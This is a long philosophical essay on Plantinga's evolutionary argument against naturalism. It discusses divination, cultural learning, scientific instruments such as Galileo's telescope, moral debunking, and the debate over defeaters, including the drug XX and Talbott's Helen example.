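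Hong and Henrich also asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works. The average answer was 64%, and only 9% said never. That average may be a reasonable estimate of how often patients recover afterwards. If 64% of illnesses pass without treatment, someone who counted recoveries after a sacrifice would get the same figure. The mistake would be to think that the sacrifice made a difference, and to discover it, people would need to know how often patients recover without one.

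In Hong and Henrich's model, people make exactly this mistake, because they don't compare a method's success rate with chance. Each person's belief about how often the method works has two parameters, α and β, which represent the evidence for and against it. The person's average estimate is

α / (α + β).

Newcomers start with a prior and learn from what others report, what others do, and their own experience. A person draws a probability of success, p, from the range they consider plausible, and uses the method if p × b > c, where b is the benefit of success and c is what the person gives up to use it.

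In the simulations, the method's true success rate was 10%. When everyone reported their results honestly, the average estimate settled at 11% if newcomers started with α at 1, 22% if they started with α at 10, and 34% if they started with α at 20. Many generations of failures did not correct the overestimates because every newcomer started again from the same prior, much as in the chains of Bayesian learners.

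Underreporting has a similar effect. Suppose a method works 10% of the time, and people report all their successes but only 40% of their failures. Out of 100 attempts, others will hear about 10 successes and 36 failures, so the method will seem to work about 22% of the time. Diviners have an obvious reason to advertise their successes, and people who already believe in the method may overlook its failures or blame them on the diviner's lack of skill or a mistake in the ritual.

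Watching what others do can be misleading too. If a cure is worth ten times what the diviner charges, it makes sense to pay for even a 15% chance of success. Neighbours who see a sick man pay can't tell whether he is nearly certain of a cure or just desperate, and may take his payment as evidence that divination works.

The model shows that sensible learners can overrate a useless method, but not how much each cause contributed among the Yi, because nobody measured how many failures went unreported there. Nuosu diviners evaluate outcomes and refine their practices, as Hong and Henrich (2025) describe in *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination*, so these traditions do not survive merely because nobody checks them.

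Rainmaking is another example. Hong and Henrich think that Chinese historical texts probably leave out many failed attempts to bring rain. But even a complete record could mislead. Suppose the chance of rain in a drought is 10% each day, and people continue a ritual until it rains or 20 days have passed. It will rain during about 88% of these rituals even if they have no effect (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). If the chronicler leaves out half the failures, the ritual will seem to succeed about 94% of the time. Readers could find the mistake by checking how often it rained in droughts when nobody performed the ritual, but there would be few of those if everyone believed in it.

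### Copying without understanding

If people can't see which steps matter, perhaps they should copy all of them. Levy and Alfano argue that cumulative culture depends on habits of this kind, which philosophers usually count as intellectual vices. They describe a 1993 experiment in which someone pulled in sweets using a rake with its teeth down, so that many slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees who had watched this turned the rake over and used the flat side, while children tended to copy what they had seen. Although the chimpanzees seem more thoughtful, a child who skipped steps that seemed pointless would be in danger if she later had to prepare manioc.

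Levy and Alfano think teachers need a matching vice, dogmatism, and that false beliefs may help too. If nobody can see the point of a practice, people may abandon it unless they have some reason to continue, even a false one. This could well be true of the Fijian taboos, since a hungry woman might find it easier to refuse moray eel if she feared for her child's skin. But Levy and Alfano do not show that practices with false explanations last longer than practices with no explanation. People cooked maize with ash for centuries, and many of them gave no reason except custom.

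Other researchers think people copy more intelligently than this. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the psychologist Hugo Mercier, for example, argue that even children judge whom to trust. Levy and Alfano reply that people copy closely when an expert demonstrates steps whose purpose they can't see, and that the signs people use to judge claims are easy to fake. They cite a finding that people accept a claim as readily when one person repeats it as when several people make it. This supports their case against individual judgement, but it also makes copying look less reliable, because a group can mistake one person's repeated error for a consensus.

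They consider cumulative culture a model example of knowledge. To the possible objection that it is only know-how, like being able to ride a bicycle, they answer that it also includes many propositions, such as that maize needs ash and that women who eat certain fish will have children who look like fish. But nobody can know something false, so only the claim about maize could be knowledge. When a tradition works, people may know what to do, and perhaps what harm it prevents, without knowing why it works.

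The Fijian figures suggest that more than luck is involved when a belief of this kind is true. At least 87% of women avoided each of the five toxic animals in pregnancy, but no more than 37% avoided any of the safe ones, so the taboos vary with the danger. If women copy those whose families do well, as Henrich and Henrich think, harmful advice will tend to disappear and the process will be fairly reliable. But the woman who copies need not be reliable herself, because the same readiness to copy would lead her to consult diviners if she had grown up among people who did. Copying without understanding therefore yields mostly true beliefs only when a tradition's results have influenced what people pass on.

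### Beliefs that bind groups

A tradition's results can influence whether people pass it on without making it any truer. The philosopher Taylor Davis bases an evolutionary debunking argument on this possibility. Launonen and Visala set out the argument and try to answer it in *Milvian Bridges in Science, Religion, and Theology*. Davis draws on the theory that belief in gods who watch people and punish wrongdoing made large-scale cooperation possible, beginning about 12,000 years ago. Large groups are vulnerable to free riders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing. People who fear divine punishment are less likely to cheat, and they show others that they can be trusted by taking part in demanding rituals. Groups that shared such beliefs then outcompeted groups that did not.

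If the theory is right, these beliefs would have spread whether or not any god existed. The Fijian taboos are different, because avoiding moray eel would not protect anyone if moray eels were harmless. Wilkins and Griffiths had already denied that a "Milvian bridge" leads from the success of religious beliefs to their truth. Davis makes the same claim about cultural success, and contrasts religion with science, where a theory spreads partly because its predictions come true.

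Davis also points to geography. Children in India and the United States learn the same astronomy, but belief in karma is much more common in India, and Christianity in the United States. Christianity became popular in the Philippines after the Spanish colonised the islands, not because Filipinos had arrived at it independently. This appeal to geography is probably the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the theory about cooperation. If most people would have held a different religion had they grown up elsewhere, then the way they acquired their beliefs is unreliable on the points where religions disagree.

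This does not show that any particular religion is false. Davis also accepts that independent evidence may justify someone's belief, but thinks few ordinary believers have such evidence. Launonen and Visala mention the chemist August Kekulé, who supposedly got the idea that benzene is ring-shaped from a dream about a snake biting its tail. The dream was not evidence for the theory, but later experiments supported it.

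Launonen and Visala mainly reply that Davis unfairly compares the beliefs of scientific experts with those of ordinary religious people. Many people hold confused beliefs about science too. In a 1994 study, for example, some American students attributed diabetes to "bad blood". Theologians argue and criticise one another much as other scholars do. Historians and philosophers also disagree a great deal and seldom make predictions, but few people conclude that their methods have nothing to do with truth. Launonen and Visala place theology on the same scale as the natural sciences but well below them, near the bottom with ethics and philosophy. They think ordinary believers can be justified in trusting theologians, because clergy learn from theologians and teach their congregations. Most people trust experts about climate change in the same way.

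Launonen and Visala also find some agreement across cultures. For example, Greek and Hindu thinkers both argued from order in nature to a supernatural designer. For specifically Christian beliefs, they cite a survey of more than 1,400 scholarly publications on the death and resurrection of Jesus. About 75% of the publications favoured at least one argument that his tomb was found empty. This is weak evidence, because people who already believe in the resurrection are probably more likely to write about it. Launonen and Visala say that a strong case would have to show that evidence plays a larger part in conversions to Christianity than in conversions away from it.

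The comparison with other scholars shows that a belief can spread through trust and still be sensitive to evidence, but only if the experts would have taught something else had the evidence been different. Churches have often required people to accept certain doctrines before becoming priests or teaching theology. Where they do, the experts may agree only because people who rejected those doctrines were excluded.

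## The record of science: can invented methods outgrow evolved faculties?

Scientists also take most of their beliefs from teachers and books, and they too can shut out dissenters. But they use instruments and methods of testing that nobody is born with, and several philosophers, including Paul Churchland, think this answers Plantinga. As DeStefano explains in *Plantinga's Innocent Assumption* (2023), Churchland thinks Plantinga wrongly assumes that belief in evolution comes from our native faculties alone. Churchland says it rests instead on the artificial senses and better ways of evaluating theories that the sciences have supplied.

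In Plantinga's own example, you can stop doubting that a lifeguard swims well once you have watched him swim a mile. In the same way, a naturalist could accept that evolved faculties are often unreliable and still trust a theory that has passed good tests.

In *Response to Churchland*, Segal and Plantinga (2010) reject two of Churchland's premises and add that his conclusion entails Plantinga's. If Churchland allows that native faculties are unreliable given naturalism and evolution, he does concede Plantinga's first claim. But Plantinga also needs the naturalist to have no independent reason to trust the theory of evolution, and Churchland offers one. However, assessing that reason depends on native faculties such as eyesight, which Plantinga's doubt also covers.

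Geoff Childers, another critic of Plantinga, makes a similar reply about culture. People learn much of what they know from others, so doubts about their evolved minds don't settle whether that knowledge is true. Childers thinks our minds are less reliable than we suppose, which helps explain why science is so useful. This seems right, but people also learn divination from others, so culture alone can't be the answer, and it matters what people do to a belief before they pass it on.

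Boudry and Vlerick give the fullest account of what scientists do. They quote Plantinga's claim that science extends our ordinary ways of learning, and so can succeed only if there is a "match between our cognitive faculties and the world". Here they accuse him of the foundationalist fallacy, because scientists have added a great deal to the faculties they started with. They call these added supports "scaffolding", a term they borrow from Kim Sterelny. Written notation lets people store and manipulate more information than anyone can remember, and microscopes and spectrometers detect things nobody can see. Scientists also work in groups and start from what earlier generations found.

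The theory of evolution conflicts with how people naturally think. People tend to assume that each species has a fixed essence, such as a hidden nature that makes a tiger a tiger. Boudry and Vlerick regard this assumption as a useful shortcut for quick judgements about animals. Darwin's theory instead treats a species as a population of varying individuals with no fixed essence. In Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners, beliefs drift towards what people already expect. If biologists had only passed beliefs to one another, we would expect those beliefs to have drifted back towards fixed species, but they have not. This is some evidence that the facts influenced biologists' beliefs, but it is not conclusive, because theologians have also preserved doctrines that few people would think of by themselves, such as the Trinity.

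### How poor observers can build good methods

It may seem impossible for people who are mostly wrong to produce a set of beliefs that are mostly true. But suppose a question has ten possible answers, and an observer picks the right one with probability r. A second observer is equally good, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. When the two agree, the probability that they are right is

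r² / [r² + (1 − r)² / 9].

If two observers are each right only 30% of the time, an answer they agree on has about a 62% chance of being right. If a third such observer also agrees, the chance rises to 86%. So poor observers can end up with mostly true beliefs by keeping only the answers they agree on. But two such observers agree on only 14% of questions, so they have to discard their answers to the rest.

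If the observers instead share a bias, so that whenever they are wrong they choose the same wrong answer, they are right only about 16% of the time when they agree. That is worse than either of them alone. Since all human observers have much the same eyes and brains, adding more of them may not help. Adding instruments that work in different ways is better. A mercury thermometer and one that measures the electrical resistance of platinum can both be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

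Agreement about observations still does not explain them. For that, people need theories that make predictions. Boudry and Vlerick quote the philosopher Michael Levin's point that we can discover and correct our errors by comparing these predictions with what we observe. Precise predictions are the most useful because a false theory is less likely to get them right. Suppose a theory has a 1 in 100 chance of being true and makes a prediction that a false theory would get right one time in 20. If the prediction succeeds, the odds that the theory is true rise 20-fold. Three such successes turn odds of 1 to 99 into 8,000 to 99, or about 81 to 1. This assumes that a false theory that passes one test is no more likely than other false theories to pass the next.

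People also have to notice when a prediction has failed and admit it, and they are often bad at this when they think alone. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith concludes from psychological research that reflection is much less valuable than philosophers suppose, because people often can't tell why they believe what they do and thinking it over doesn't reliably improve their beliefs. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies that this evidence concerns *individual reflection*, in which someone weighs reasons alone. In *social reflection*, people weigh reasons together, as when one person makes a claim and another disagrees and asks for grounds.

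People can reflect on a belief by examining the evidence for it, without looking inside their own minds. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without asking why she believes the defendant is guilty. Similarly, when scientists publish their data, critics can judge whether the data support the conclusion, whatever the scientists' motives. Criticism probably helps most when the critics have different biases. Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith has not shown social reflection to be unreliable, and does not argue that reflection is reliable overall.

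### Venus through a telescope

Galileo's observations of Venus are a good example of an instrument correcting the senses. To the naked eye, Venus is a bright point that never changes much in size. But its distance from us should change a great deal, both in Ptolemy's system, which has the Earth at the centre, and in Copernicus's, which has the Sun there. In modern figures, Venus is 0.72 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the ratio of its greatest distance from us to its least is about

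(1 + 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 6.

Venus should therefore look about six times as wide when it is nearest as when it is farthest. In his unsigned preface to Copernicus's 1543 book, Andreas Osiander used the apparent lack of any such change to argue that astronomers' hypotheses need not be true.

In late 1610, Galileo watched Venus through a telescope as it changed from a small round disc to a large crescent. People had missed the change in size because Venus is small and its glare hides its shape. Galileo also saw Venus's lit side nearly full, which counted against Ptolemy. In the usual version of Ptolemy's system, we could never see this because Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun.

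People had some reason to trust the telescope. In August 1609, Galileo had taken Venetian senators up a bell tower and shown them ships that they could not see with the naked eye until at least two hours later. But after he demonstrated a telescope in Bologna in April 1610, a critic named Martin Horky complained that it worked wonders on Earth but gave false images of the heavens, making single stars look double. His worry was reasonable because early lenses were poor. By the spring of 1611, Jesuit astronomers in Rome had seen the phases of Venus through their own telescopes, so a flaw in Galileo's instrument was no longer a likely explanation for what he had seen.

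All telescopes might still have had the same fault, but radar provides a check without lenses. Since 1961, astronomers have bounced radio waves off Venus and timed the echoes. An echo takes about 4.6 minutes to return when Venus is nearest and nearly 29 minutes when it is on the far side of the Sun, about six times as long. Telescopes give the same ratio, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if both methods were wrong.

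### Wanting to find out

People build telescopes to study Venus because they want to know the truth about it, and selection may never have favoured that desire. In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, the philosopher David Papineau explains how creatures could come to seek truth even if they did not evolve to do so. He starts from puzzles that most people get wrong. Suppose that 1% of people like you have a certain cancer, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of people without the disease. If you test positive, your chance of having the cancer is 10/109, or about 9%, because out of 1,000 people the test will give 10 true positives and 99 false ones. Yet many people would conclude from the positive result that you probably have cancer.

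Once people know their intuitions about such questions are wrong, they can decide to calculate instead. Papineau thinks they need two abilities for this, both of which probably evolved for other reasons. One is understanding other minds. By about the age of four, children know that if someone moves Sally's sweets while she is away, she will look for them in the wrong place. A creature that understands this can want to avoid Sally's mistake. It can do so without an abstract idea of truth, just by wanting to know whether the tiger is in the tree.

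The other ability is working out how to get what one wants by combining separate pieces of knowledge. An animal might shake trees to get fruit and throw things to drive off bears, yet never think of shaking a tree to get fruit to throw at a bear. People can make such connections, so they can also work out which methods lead to true answers. Papineau's examples of such methods include written records, double-entry bookkeeping and the procedures of law courts. Once someone has invented a method, others can learn it at school without understanding why it works. Their old intuitions persist, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does, but they know which answer to trust.

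Papineau also suggests that selection may have made people want truth for its own sake, much as it made them want food and warmth without thinking about reproduction. He points out that people study the origin of the universe, even though doing so has no obvious practical use. This is weak evidence, and he admits that culture could explain it instead. People who want the truth also need a good method for finding it. Hong and Henrich found that most people who consult diviners want accurate answers too.

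### Who reads the instruments?

Someone with an evolved mind has to read every instrument, and this could go wrong if human perception has built-in assumptions that no further information can change. Churchland himself considers this possibility in a passage that Fodor (1988) quotes in *A Reply to Churchland's Perceptual Plasticity*. People would then tend to agree about what they see, but Churchland says this would be "a universal dogmatism, not an innocent Eden of objectivity". Their agreement would not be evidence that they were right, just as it is not for the two observers who always make the same mistake.

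The example of Venus suggests that instruments can partly make up for weak faculties by replacing hard perceptual tasks with easier ones. Human eyes are bad at judging the size of a bright point in the sky but good at telling a disc from a crescent, and the telescope let astronomers rely on the second ability instead of the first. Many instruments work similarly. A thermometer lets people judge temperature by the height of a column, and a Geiger counter lets them detect radiation by listening for clicks. Selection plausibly favoured accuracy about shapes, positions and sounds, because animals use this information for so many purposes. A built-in error would also have to distort people's telescope observations and radar timings in matching ways, or they would notice that the results disagree.

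An error that affected every observation in the same way would produce no such disagreement. More instruments can't settle the separate question of whether it is circular to defend our faculties with results we obtained by using them.

A more ordinary problem is that people can observe a result correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, as doctors did when they gave up on citrus because lime juice had failed. When a test fails, scientists have to judge which of several beliefs it has refuted, and better instruments do not settle that question. Even a community that tests its beliefs can go backwards, as Vaesen and Houkes allowed for in their model of science.

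### Successful theories that were false

The phases of Venus counted against Ptolemy, but they did not show that Copernicus was right. In the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Venus then shows the same phases and changes of size as in Copernicus's system. Tycho was wrong about the Earth, but Galileo could not have discovered this by watching these changes. Strong evidence that the Earth moves came in the 1720s, when James Bradley found that the stars appear to shift slightly over the course of each year in a way that the Earth's motion explains.

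Tycho's system also shows why the odds of 81 to 1 were too optimistic. Some false theories pass a first test because they agree with the true theory about everything anyone can yet observe, so they will also pass the next test of the same kind. Three successes may therefore be little better evidence than one.

Even very successful theories have turned out to be false. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to work out where an unseen planet must be, because Uranus was not moving as expected. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. Mercury was not moving quite as expected either, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed that there was unseen matter inside its orbit. Some people reported seeing a planet there, which astronomers called Vulcan, but it did not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory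 in which gravity is an effect of curved space and time rather than a force.

Many philosophers of science take such cases as a warning that today's theories will probably be replaced too. But much of what Newtonian astronomers believed was true. Neptune exists, it takes about 165 years to go round the Sun, and Newton's equations still predict the motion of most planets very accurately. Einstein's theory replaced the Newtonian explanation of why planets move as they do. So successful predictions seem to be good evidence about what exists and how it behaves, and weaker evidence about why. Traditional knowledge has a similar weakness, as when people treated maize with ash without knowing what the ash did. But scientists also test explanations, and their failure to find Vulcan eventually helped them find a better one.

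### Beliefs that nobody can test

In *EVAAN*, Blondé (2023) accepts much of the reply from testing and uses it to argue against naturalism. Blondé thinks evolution could well have made people reliable about things they can check. Early humans probably judged one another's intelligence when choosing leaders and mates, and the simplest way was to see whether what someone said was true. Checking whether swans are blue is easier than working out all the ways the belief might help or harm someone. Similarly, if Paul told his companions that the tiger was the starting signal for a race, they could ask him where the finish line was. Blondé admits that this is a "just-so story", but thinks it is at least as good as Plantinga's.

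None of this would make people reliable about metaphysics, by which Blondé means beliefs about whether supernatural things exist. Nobody can check these beliefs by observation. Naturalism is one of them, so if naturalism and evolution are both true, nobody's belief in naturalism is reliable. Blondé concludes that the combination is self-defeating, but not that it must be irrational. For example, if John believes that he isn't smart, that belief gives him a reason to distrust it, but he may still be right to hold it.

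The argument is more persuasive than Plantinga's, because it doesn't require anyone to doubt that they can see a tiger. But naturalism is more testable than the argument implies. People can check some supernatural claims, such as that a ritual brings rain, and a long record of failures is evidence against them. A naturalist who also denies that there is a God of any kind goes beyond this evidence, since a God who never intervenes would leave no trace. On that point, the naturalist is in much the same position as Plantinga's tribe with its "tiger creatures". DeStefano similarly thinks that Churchland's reply succeeds for evolution, but treats whether it also protects naturalism as a separate question.

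Evolved reliability may not extend beyond subjects that mattered for survival. Brigham, in a university thesis, calls this general worry the "Scope Objection" and argues that evolution can explain our reliability about other subjects too. Brigham's claim is plausible for arithmetic with large numbers, which no ancestor needed but which people can check in several ways, and much less plausible for subjects where nobody can check anything.

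A naturalist could also claim less. Evolving Thoughts' *Plantinga's EAAN revisited* defines naturalism as only the view that we can know nothing except what we learn by natural means. To conclude from this that there are no gods, one would also have to assume that science is the only way to know anything, which the post rejects as circular. This version survives Blondé's argument better because it gives up the claim that Plantinga and Blondé attack.

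Boudry and Vlerick think the doubt counts more against theism, because belief in a designer fits the intuitions that science has often had to correct. A theist could answer that God gave people those intuitions so that they would believe, but nobody can test that answer, so it gives an undecided person little reason to prefer theism.

### Moral beliefs

In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, Noah McKay (2023) discusses a similar problem for moral realists, who think some moral beliefs are true whatever anyone thinks or feels. Parents who believe they ought to care for their children tend to leave more descendants, whether or not the belief is true. The philosopher William FitzPatrick replies that people can correct such evolved tendencies by thinking carefully about their reasons, as they do in mathematics.

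McKay answers that moral reflection has to start somewhere, and that it starts from intuitions that evolution shaped. He compares FitzPatrick's view to telling a scientist with inaccurate data to expect the right conclusion from thinking about the data carefully enough. McKay doesn't expect culture to supply better starting points either. For example, the belief that contraception is wrong may spread because people who hold it have more children, and the belief that a group should impose its way of life on others may spread because its members conquer their neighbours.

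McKay does not think his argument threatens science. He says that animals that were wrong about quantities or causes died sooner, so scientists could start from mostly sound intuitions. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because some of those intuitions were wrong. For example, people naturally expect a moving object to stop unless something keeps pushing it, and physicists had to learn that it doesn't. They could do so because scientists with inaccurate data can repeat the experiment as well as think harder.

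It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for the belief that cruelty is wrong. People can compare it with their other moral beliefs, but those rest on intuitions too. Evidence can correct a moral opinion that depends on a factual mistake. Someone who opposes teaching girls mathematics because he thinks they can't learn it can find out from their exam results that he is wrong, but the same results won't correct someone who opposes it because he thinks women ought to obey men.

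## Can a doubted mind vouch for itself?

A physicist with the wrong intuitions about motion can repeat an experiment, but she has to see, remember and reason about the result. If she had grounds to distrust her sight, memory and reasoning all at once, repeating the experiment would not obviously help. Plantinga tries to show in the second half of his argument that every naturalist who accepts evolution has such grounds.

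Plantinga has already argued that the probability that our faculties are reliable, given naturalism and evolution, is low or inscrutable. He now says that someone who accepts both and sees this has a defeater for the belief that their own faculties are reliable. Since all their beliefs come from those faculties, they have a defeater for every belief they hold, including naturalism and evolution. They therefore cannot rationally accept the two together.

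The critic James Van Cleve asked what general principle could take us from doubting R to doubting everything else. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Plantinga answered that an undefeated reason to doubt a source is also a reason to doubt any belief you think comes only from that source. That seems fair. If you learn that a newspaper makes up its stories, you should stop believing what you have read only there. The earlier step, from a low probability to a defeater for R, is more disputed.

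### Drug XX

Plantinga supports that step with analogies. In the best known, a drug called XX makes perception, memory and reasoning unreliable in 95% of the people who take it. The other 5% have a gene that blocks it. If you come to believe that you took XX a couple of hours ago, he says, you can no longer rationally trust your own mind. Suppose it then seems to you that your doctor phones to say you have the blocking gene. In *It's No Illusion!*, Plantinga argues that this changes nothing, and he compares it to someone else's case. If Sam has taken XX, and it seems to Sam that a doctor phoned with the same news, we would hardly conclude that Sam's mind is reliable.

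Plantinga thinks any evidence a naturalist could offer for her own reliability would depend on the faculties in doubt. She might visit an imaginary laboratory at MIT that tests people's cognitive reliability, and pass. But she would be relying on those faculties to believe that the laboratory exists, that she went there and that she passed. He quotes the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who said that if we question a man's honesty, "it would be ridiculous to refer to the man's own word". Ordinary defeaters don't raise this problem. You can regain your confidence in the Frisian lifeguard by learning that he graduated from a school that requires excellent swimming, because nobody has questioned the eyes and memory you use to find this out. Plantinga rejects Churchland's appeal to scientific instruments because people need their own faculties to read them.

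For the case where the probability is inscrutable, Plantinga imagines a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates modern technology and deliberately makes some unknown number of the instruments unreliable. If the thermometer reads 30 degrees and you have no other information, you probably shouldn't believe it. The example is persuasive, but you have learned that the factory makes bad thermometers on purpose, which gives you more reason for doubt than an unknown probability alone. Fitelson and Sober point out that few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, and that this is no reason to doubt relativity.

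### Beating the odds

Merricks (2002) argues in *Conditional Probability and Defeat* that we can't generally infer a defeater from a low probability. A card player knows she had only a 1 in 2,598,960 chance of being dealt her exact five cards, but she can see them in her hand and has no reason to doubt that she holds them. Plantinga agrees that low probability does not always defeat a belief, so he needs his analogies to show that it does in this case.

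Merricks thinks Plantinga's analogies fail to match the naturalist's situation. We had no reason to think that the population Plantinga imagines was reliable, but the naturalist was entitled to trust her own mind before she heard of evolution. In another of the analogies, you believe that an evil demon created you and gives its creatures mostly false beliefs. You would conclude directly from this that your own beliefs are mostly false, whereas naturalism and evolution together imply only that reliable minds are improbable.

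In Merricks's analogy, you have used a telephone for years without trouble, and then learn that nearly all telephones from the same company are unreliable. It would be sensible to conclude that you were lucky to get a reliable one. Similarly, Merricks says that if he learned that his brother came from a source that rarely produces reliable minds, he would conclude from growing up with him that his brother was an exception.

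The telephone example is a good answer to the general inference, but it doesn't quite fit the naturalist either. You used your ears and memory to find out that the telephone worked, and the news about the company gave you no reason to doubt those. Nobody has an equally independent record of their own mind as a whole. Merricks can reply that trust in one's own mind never depended on such a record. He admits that anyone who accepts Plantinga's conclusion may reject Merricks's analogies, but adds that Plantinga's repaired analogies will likewise persuade only people who already agree with Plantinga.

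Merricks suggested that Plantinga needs a principle specifically about the origin of our faculties, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Plantinga supplied one. He holds that a belief has *warrant*, the quality that turns true belief into knowledge, only if the part of the mind that produced it aims at truth. If evolution was unguided, he says, our minds aim at fitness if they aim at anything. But Wilkins and Griffiths would deny that aiming at fitness rules out aiming at truth, because tracking truth may be how a brain contributes to fitness. The principle therefore brings back the earlier dispute about what selection favours.

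### The lottery

Fitelson and Sober use a lottery to show how hard it is to derive rules about belief from probabilities. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.99% chance of losing. If a high probability were always enough for belief, you should believe that each ticket will lose, which contradicts your belief that one will win. A high probability isn't always necessary either. If you reasonably accept each of several hundred very probable claims, it seems reasonable to accept them all together, though the chance that they are all true may be small.

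Plantinga therefore needs a reason to move from "R is improbable given N and E" to "a naturalist should give up R." This doesn't refute him, as he says he isn't relying on a simple threshold.

Fitelson and Sober also object that giving up R, the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true, does not mean giving up everything. Someone could stop believing that at least 90% of their beliefs are true and still think that at least half of them are. This is correct, but it doesn't help much unless they can tell which ones are true. If a newspaper gets 60% of its stories right, you shouldn't believe a particular story just because the paper printed it. You would need evidence about whether the paper is more accurate on some subjects than others.

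### Which evidence counts?

Richard Otte objects that Plantinga leaves out other information that makes R likely. He suggests considering only the possible worlds that are consistent with our experience. Fitelson and Sober use cards to make a related point. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full deck is 1 in 52, but if you draw it and have good evidence that the deck is standard, you accept that something unlikely happened.

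According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Plantinga agrees that it is hard to say what we should take into account when we judge how likely R is. But some restriction is clearly necessary. If a naturalist could add R itself to the evidence, she would get

P(R | N and E and R) = 1,

and people who had taken XX could restore their confidence in the same way. Plantinga therefore calls a further belief a *defeater-deflector* only if it legitimately prevents the doubt from arising. Cross collects his conditions. The belief must make R likely when we add it to N and E, but it must not be R in other words or a conjunction that includes R. In one version, the naturalist also must not believe it on the evidence of R.

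Cross argues that the last condition rules out either too much or too little. If it excludes every belief that presupposes reliable faculties, it excludes all beliefs, so the theist can't use any to deflect doubts either. If it excludes only beliefs explicitly inferred from R, the naturalist can still appeal to many beliefs, such as that her predictions have mostly come true or that her eyesight is good, because she didn't infer either from the general reliability of her mind.

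The dilemma seems right, but Plantinga says only that his conditions are necessary, not that they are enough. He could add another condition to exclude these examples, but it would have to allow whatever he relies on himself, and he hasn't said what it is. So his case depends on whether the naturalist is like someone who has taken XX.

Cross thinks this depends on what XX does to people. XX is frightening only if it could have given you the experiences you are having now. If it puts 95% of people into a coma in which they believe only that they itch, and you don't itch, you can be confident that you are immune. Or suppose a pill makes 99% of people severely paranoid within an hour, and ninety minutes after taking it you feel calm and don't suspect anyone of anything. People with paranoid delusions may deny being paranoid, but they still have fears that they think are justified, and you have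 none.

### Helen and the pink elephants

William Talbott had already used this point in an example, which Plantinga describes in his reply. Twenty scientists, including Helen, take XX, and exactly one of them has the blocking gene. Helen watches the others start to behave as if they see pink elephants and have forgotten their chemistry. She sees no elephants and still seems to know her chemistry. Her experiences and memories fit together as they did before. Talbott thinks this gives her good reason to believe that she is the one with the gene.

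We can state the disagreement with Bayes's theorem. Let h be the chance that someone harmed by XX would still find their own experiences and beliefs coherent, and suppose that an immune person always would. Then

P(immune | seems coherent) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95h).

Helen's chance of being immune depends on h, the probability that an unreliable mind would seem coherent to its owner. If h is 0.01, she has an 84% chance of being immune, but if h is 0.5, she has less than a 10% chance. Talbott thinks unreliable minds would rarely seem coherent to their owners. Plantinga says seriously deluded people often have coherent beliefs, and even more often think they do. He thinks h is either inscrutable or not far from 0.5.

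His figures are less damaging to the naturalist than to Helen. If we start from his estimate of 0.41 for P(R | N and E), the chance of reliable faculties rises to 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.5), or about 58%, if h is 0.5, and to 87% if h is 0.1. But if we start from his other estimate of less than 10⁻⁵⁸, no plausible value of h will help. The outcome depends as much on the initial probability of reliable faculties as on Talbott's point about coherence.

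Plantinga also asks why we, judging Helen from outside, should trust her memory of how XX works, given that she has taken it. But an outside observer who knew that XX makes people see elephants would be right to think Helen was probably immune. And Helen believes she took XX only because she remembers taking it. If she can't trust her memory of what the drug does, it is hard to see why she should trust her memory of taking it.

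In another of Talbott's examples, a man hears that he was once exposed to ZZ, a substance that ruins people's minds, but that he and every other child then received a cure. Plantinga agrees that this man can go on trusting himself, because he learns of the danger and the cure together. But Plantinga says the naturalist knows of no cure, and he doubts that anyone could sensibly add one to the evolutionary story.

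The reply from learning and culture looks like an attempt to add a cure. A naturalist can learn from the same books that selection built human minds for fitness and that people have since corrected many of their mistakes. If the man may believe what he heard about his cure, although he heard it with possibly damaged faculties, it seems unfair to forbid the naturalist to believe that people have corrected those mistakes. The remaining difference is that his cure works by stipulation, whereas learning makes beliefs mostly true only if people correct errors fast enough and copy one another well enough.

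### Trust without argument

Michael Bergmann takes a different approach, based on Reid. Some beliefs are reasonable even though we don't infer them from anything else, and he thinks trust in our own faculties is one of them. Plantinga agrees that people trust their minds in this way and need no argument to do so. But a belief that needed no argument can still have a defeater. If you have taken XX, it doesn't matter that you never needed an argument to trust your mind before.

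Plantinga adds that you might go on trusting your mind anyway, since people can hardly do otherwise and doing so is useful. He accepts that a healthy mind would react this way to the news about XX, and that the reaction is in one sense rational. But he thinks you would stop trusting your mind if the only parts of it working were those that aim at truth. He calls this kind of reason for doubt a *purely alethic* defeater, from the Greek word for truth, and says that the naturalist has one too.

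It is hard to know what those parts of the mind would do by themselves. Cross suggests a more practical test, asking which of two conflicting beliefs we are surer of. Most of us are very sure that knowing where the water is helps an animal survive. We are much less sure how brain states get their contents, or how probable reliable minds would be in a world without God. If these beliefs conflict, it seems more reasonable to revise the ones we are less sure of. Cross wonders whether Plantinga himself, if he became convinced that naturalism and evolution were true, would give up R or decide he had misjudged the probability.

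Boucher proposes taking everyday beliefs as known from the start. A doubter doesn't have to accept this, but Plantinga's argument is aimed at people who already hold everyday beliefs. It gives them a reason to abandon those beliefs only if they are more sure of its premises than of the beliefs.

### Tests that could fail

Vlerick and Broadbent accept that no argument will persuade someone who refuses to trust any human faculty. They ask whether people who do trust their faculties to some extent can find further reasons for that trust without useless circularity. They borrow a distinction from Peter Lipton. You could check a thermometer by comparing its latest reading with its own earlier readings or with those of other thermometers. The first check is *self-certifying*, because the thermometer will almost certainly pass however bad it is. The second is circular in a sense, because it uses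 thermometers to assess a thermometer, but the thermometer could fail.

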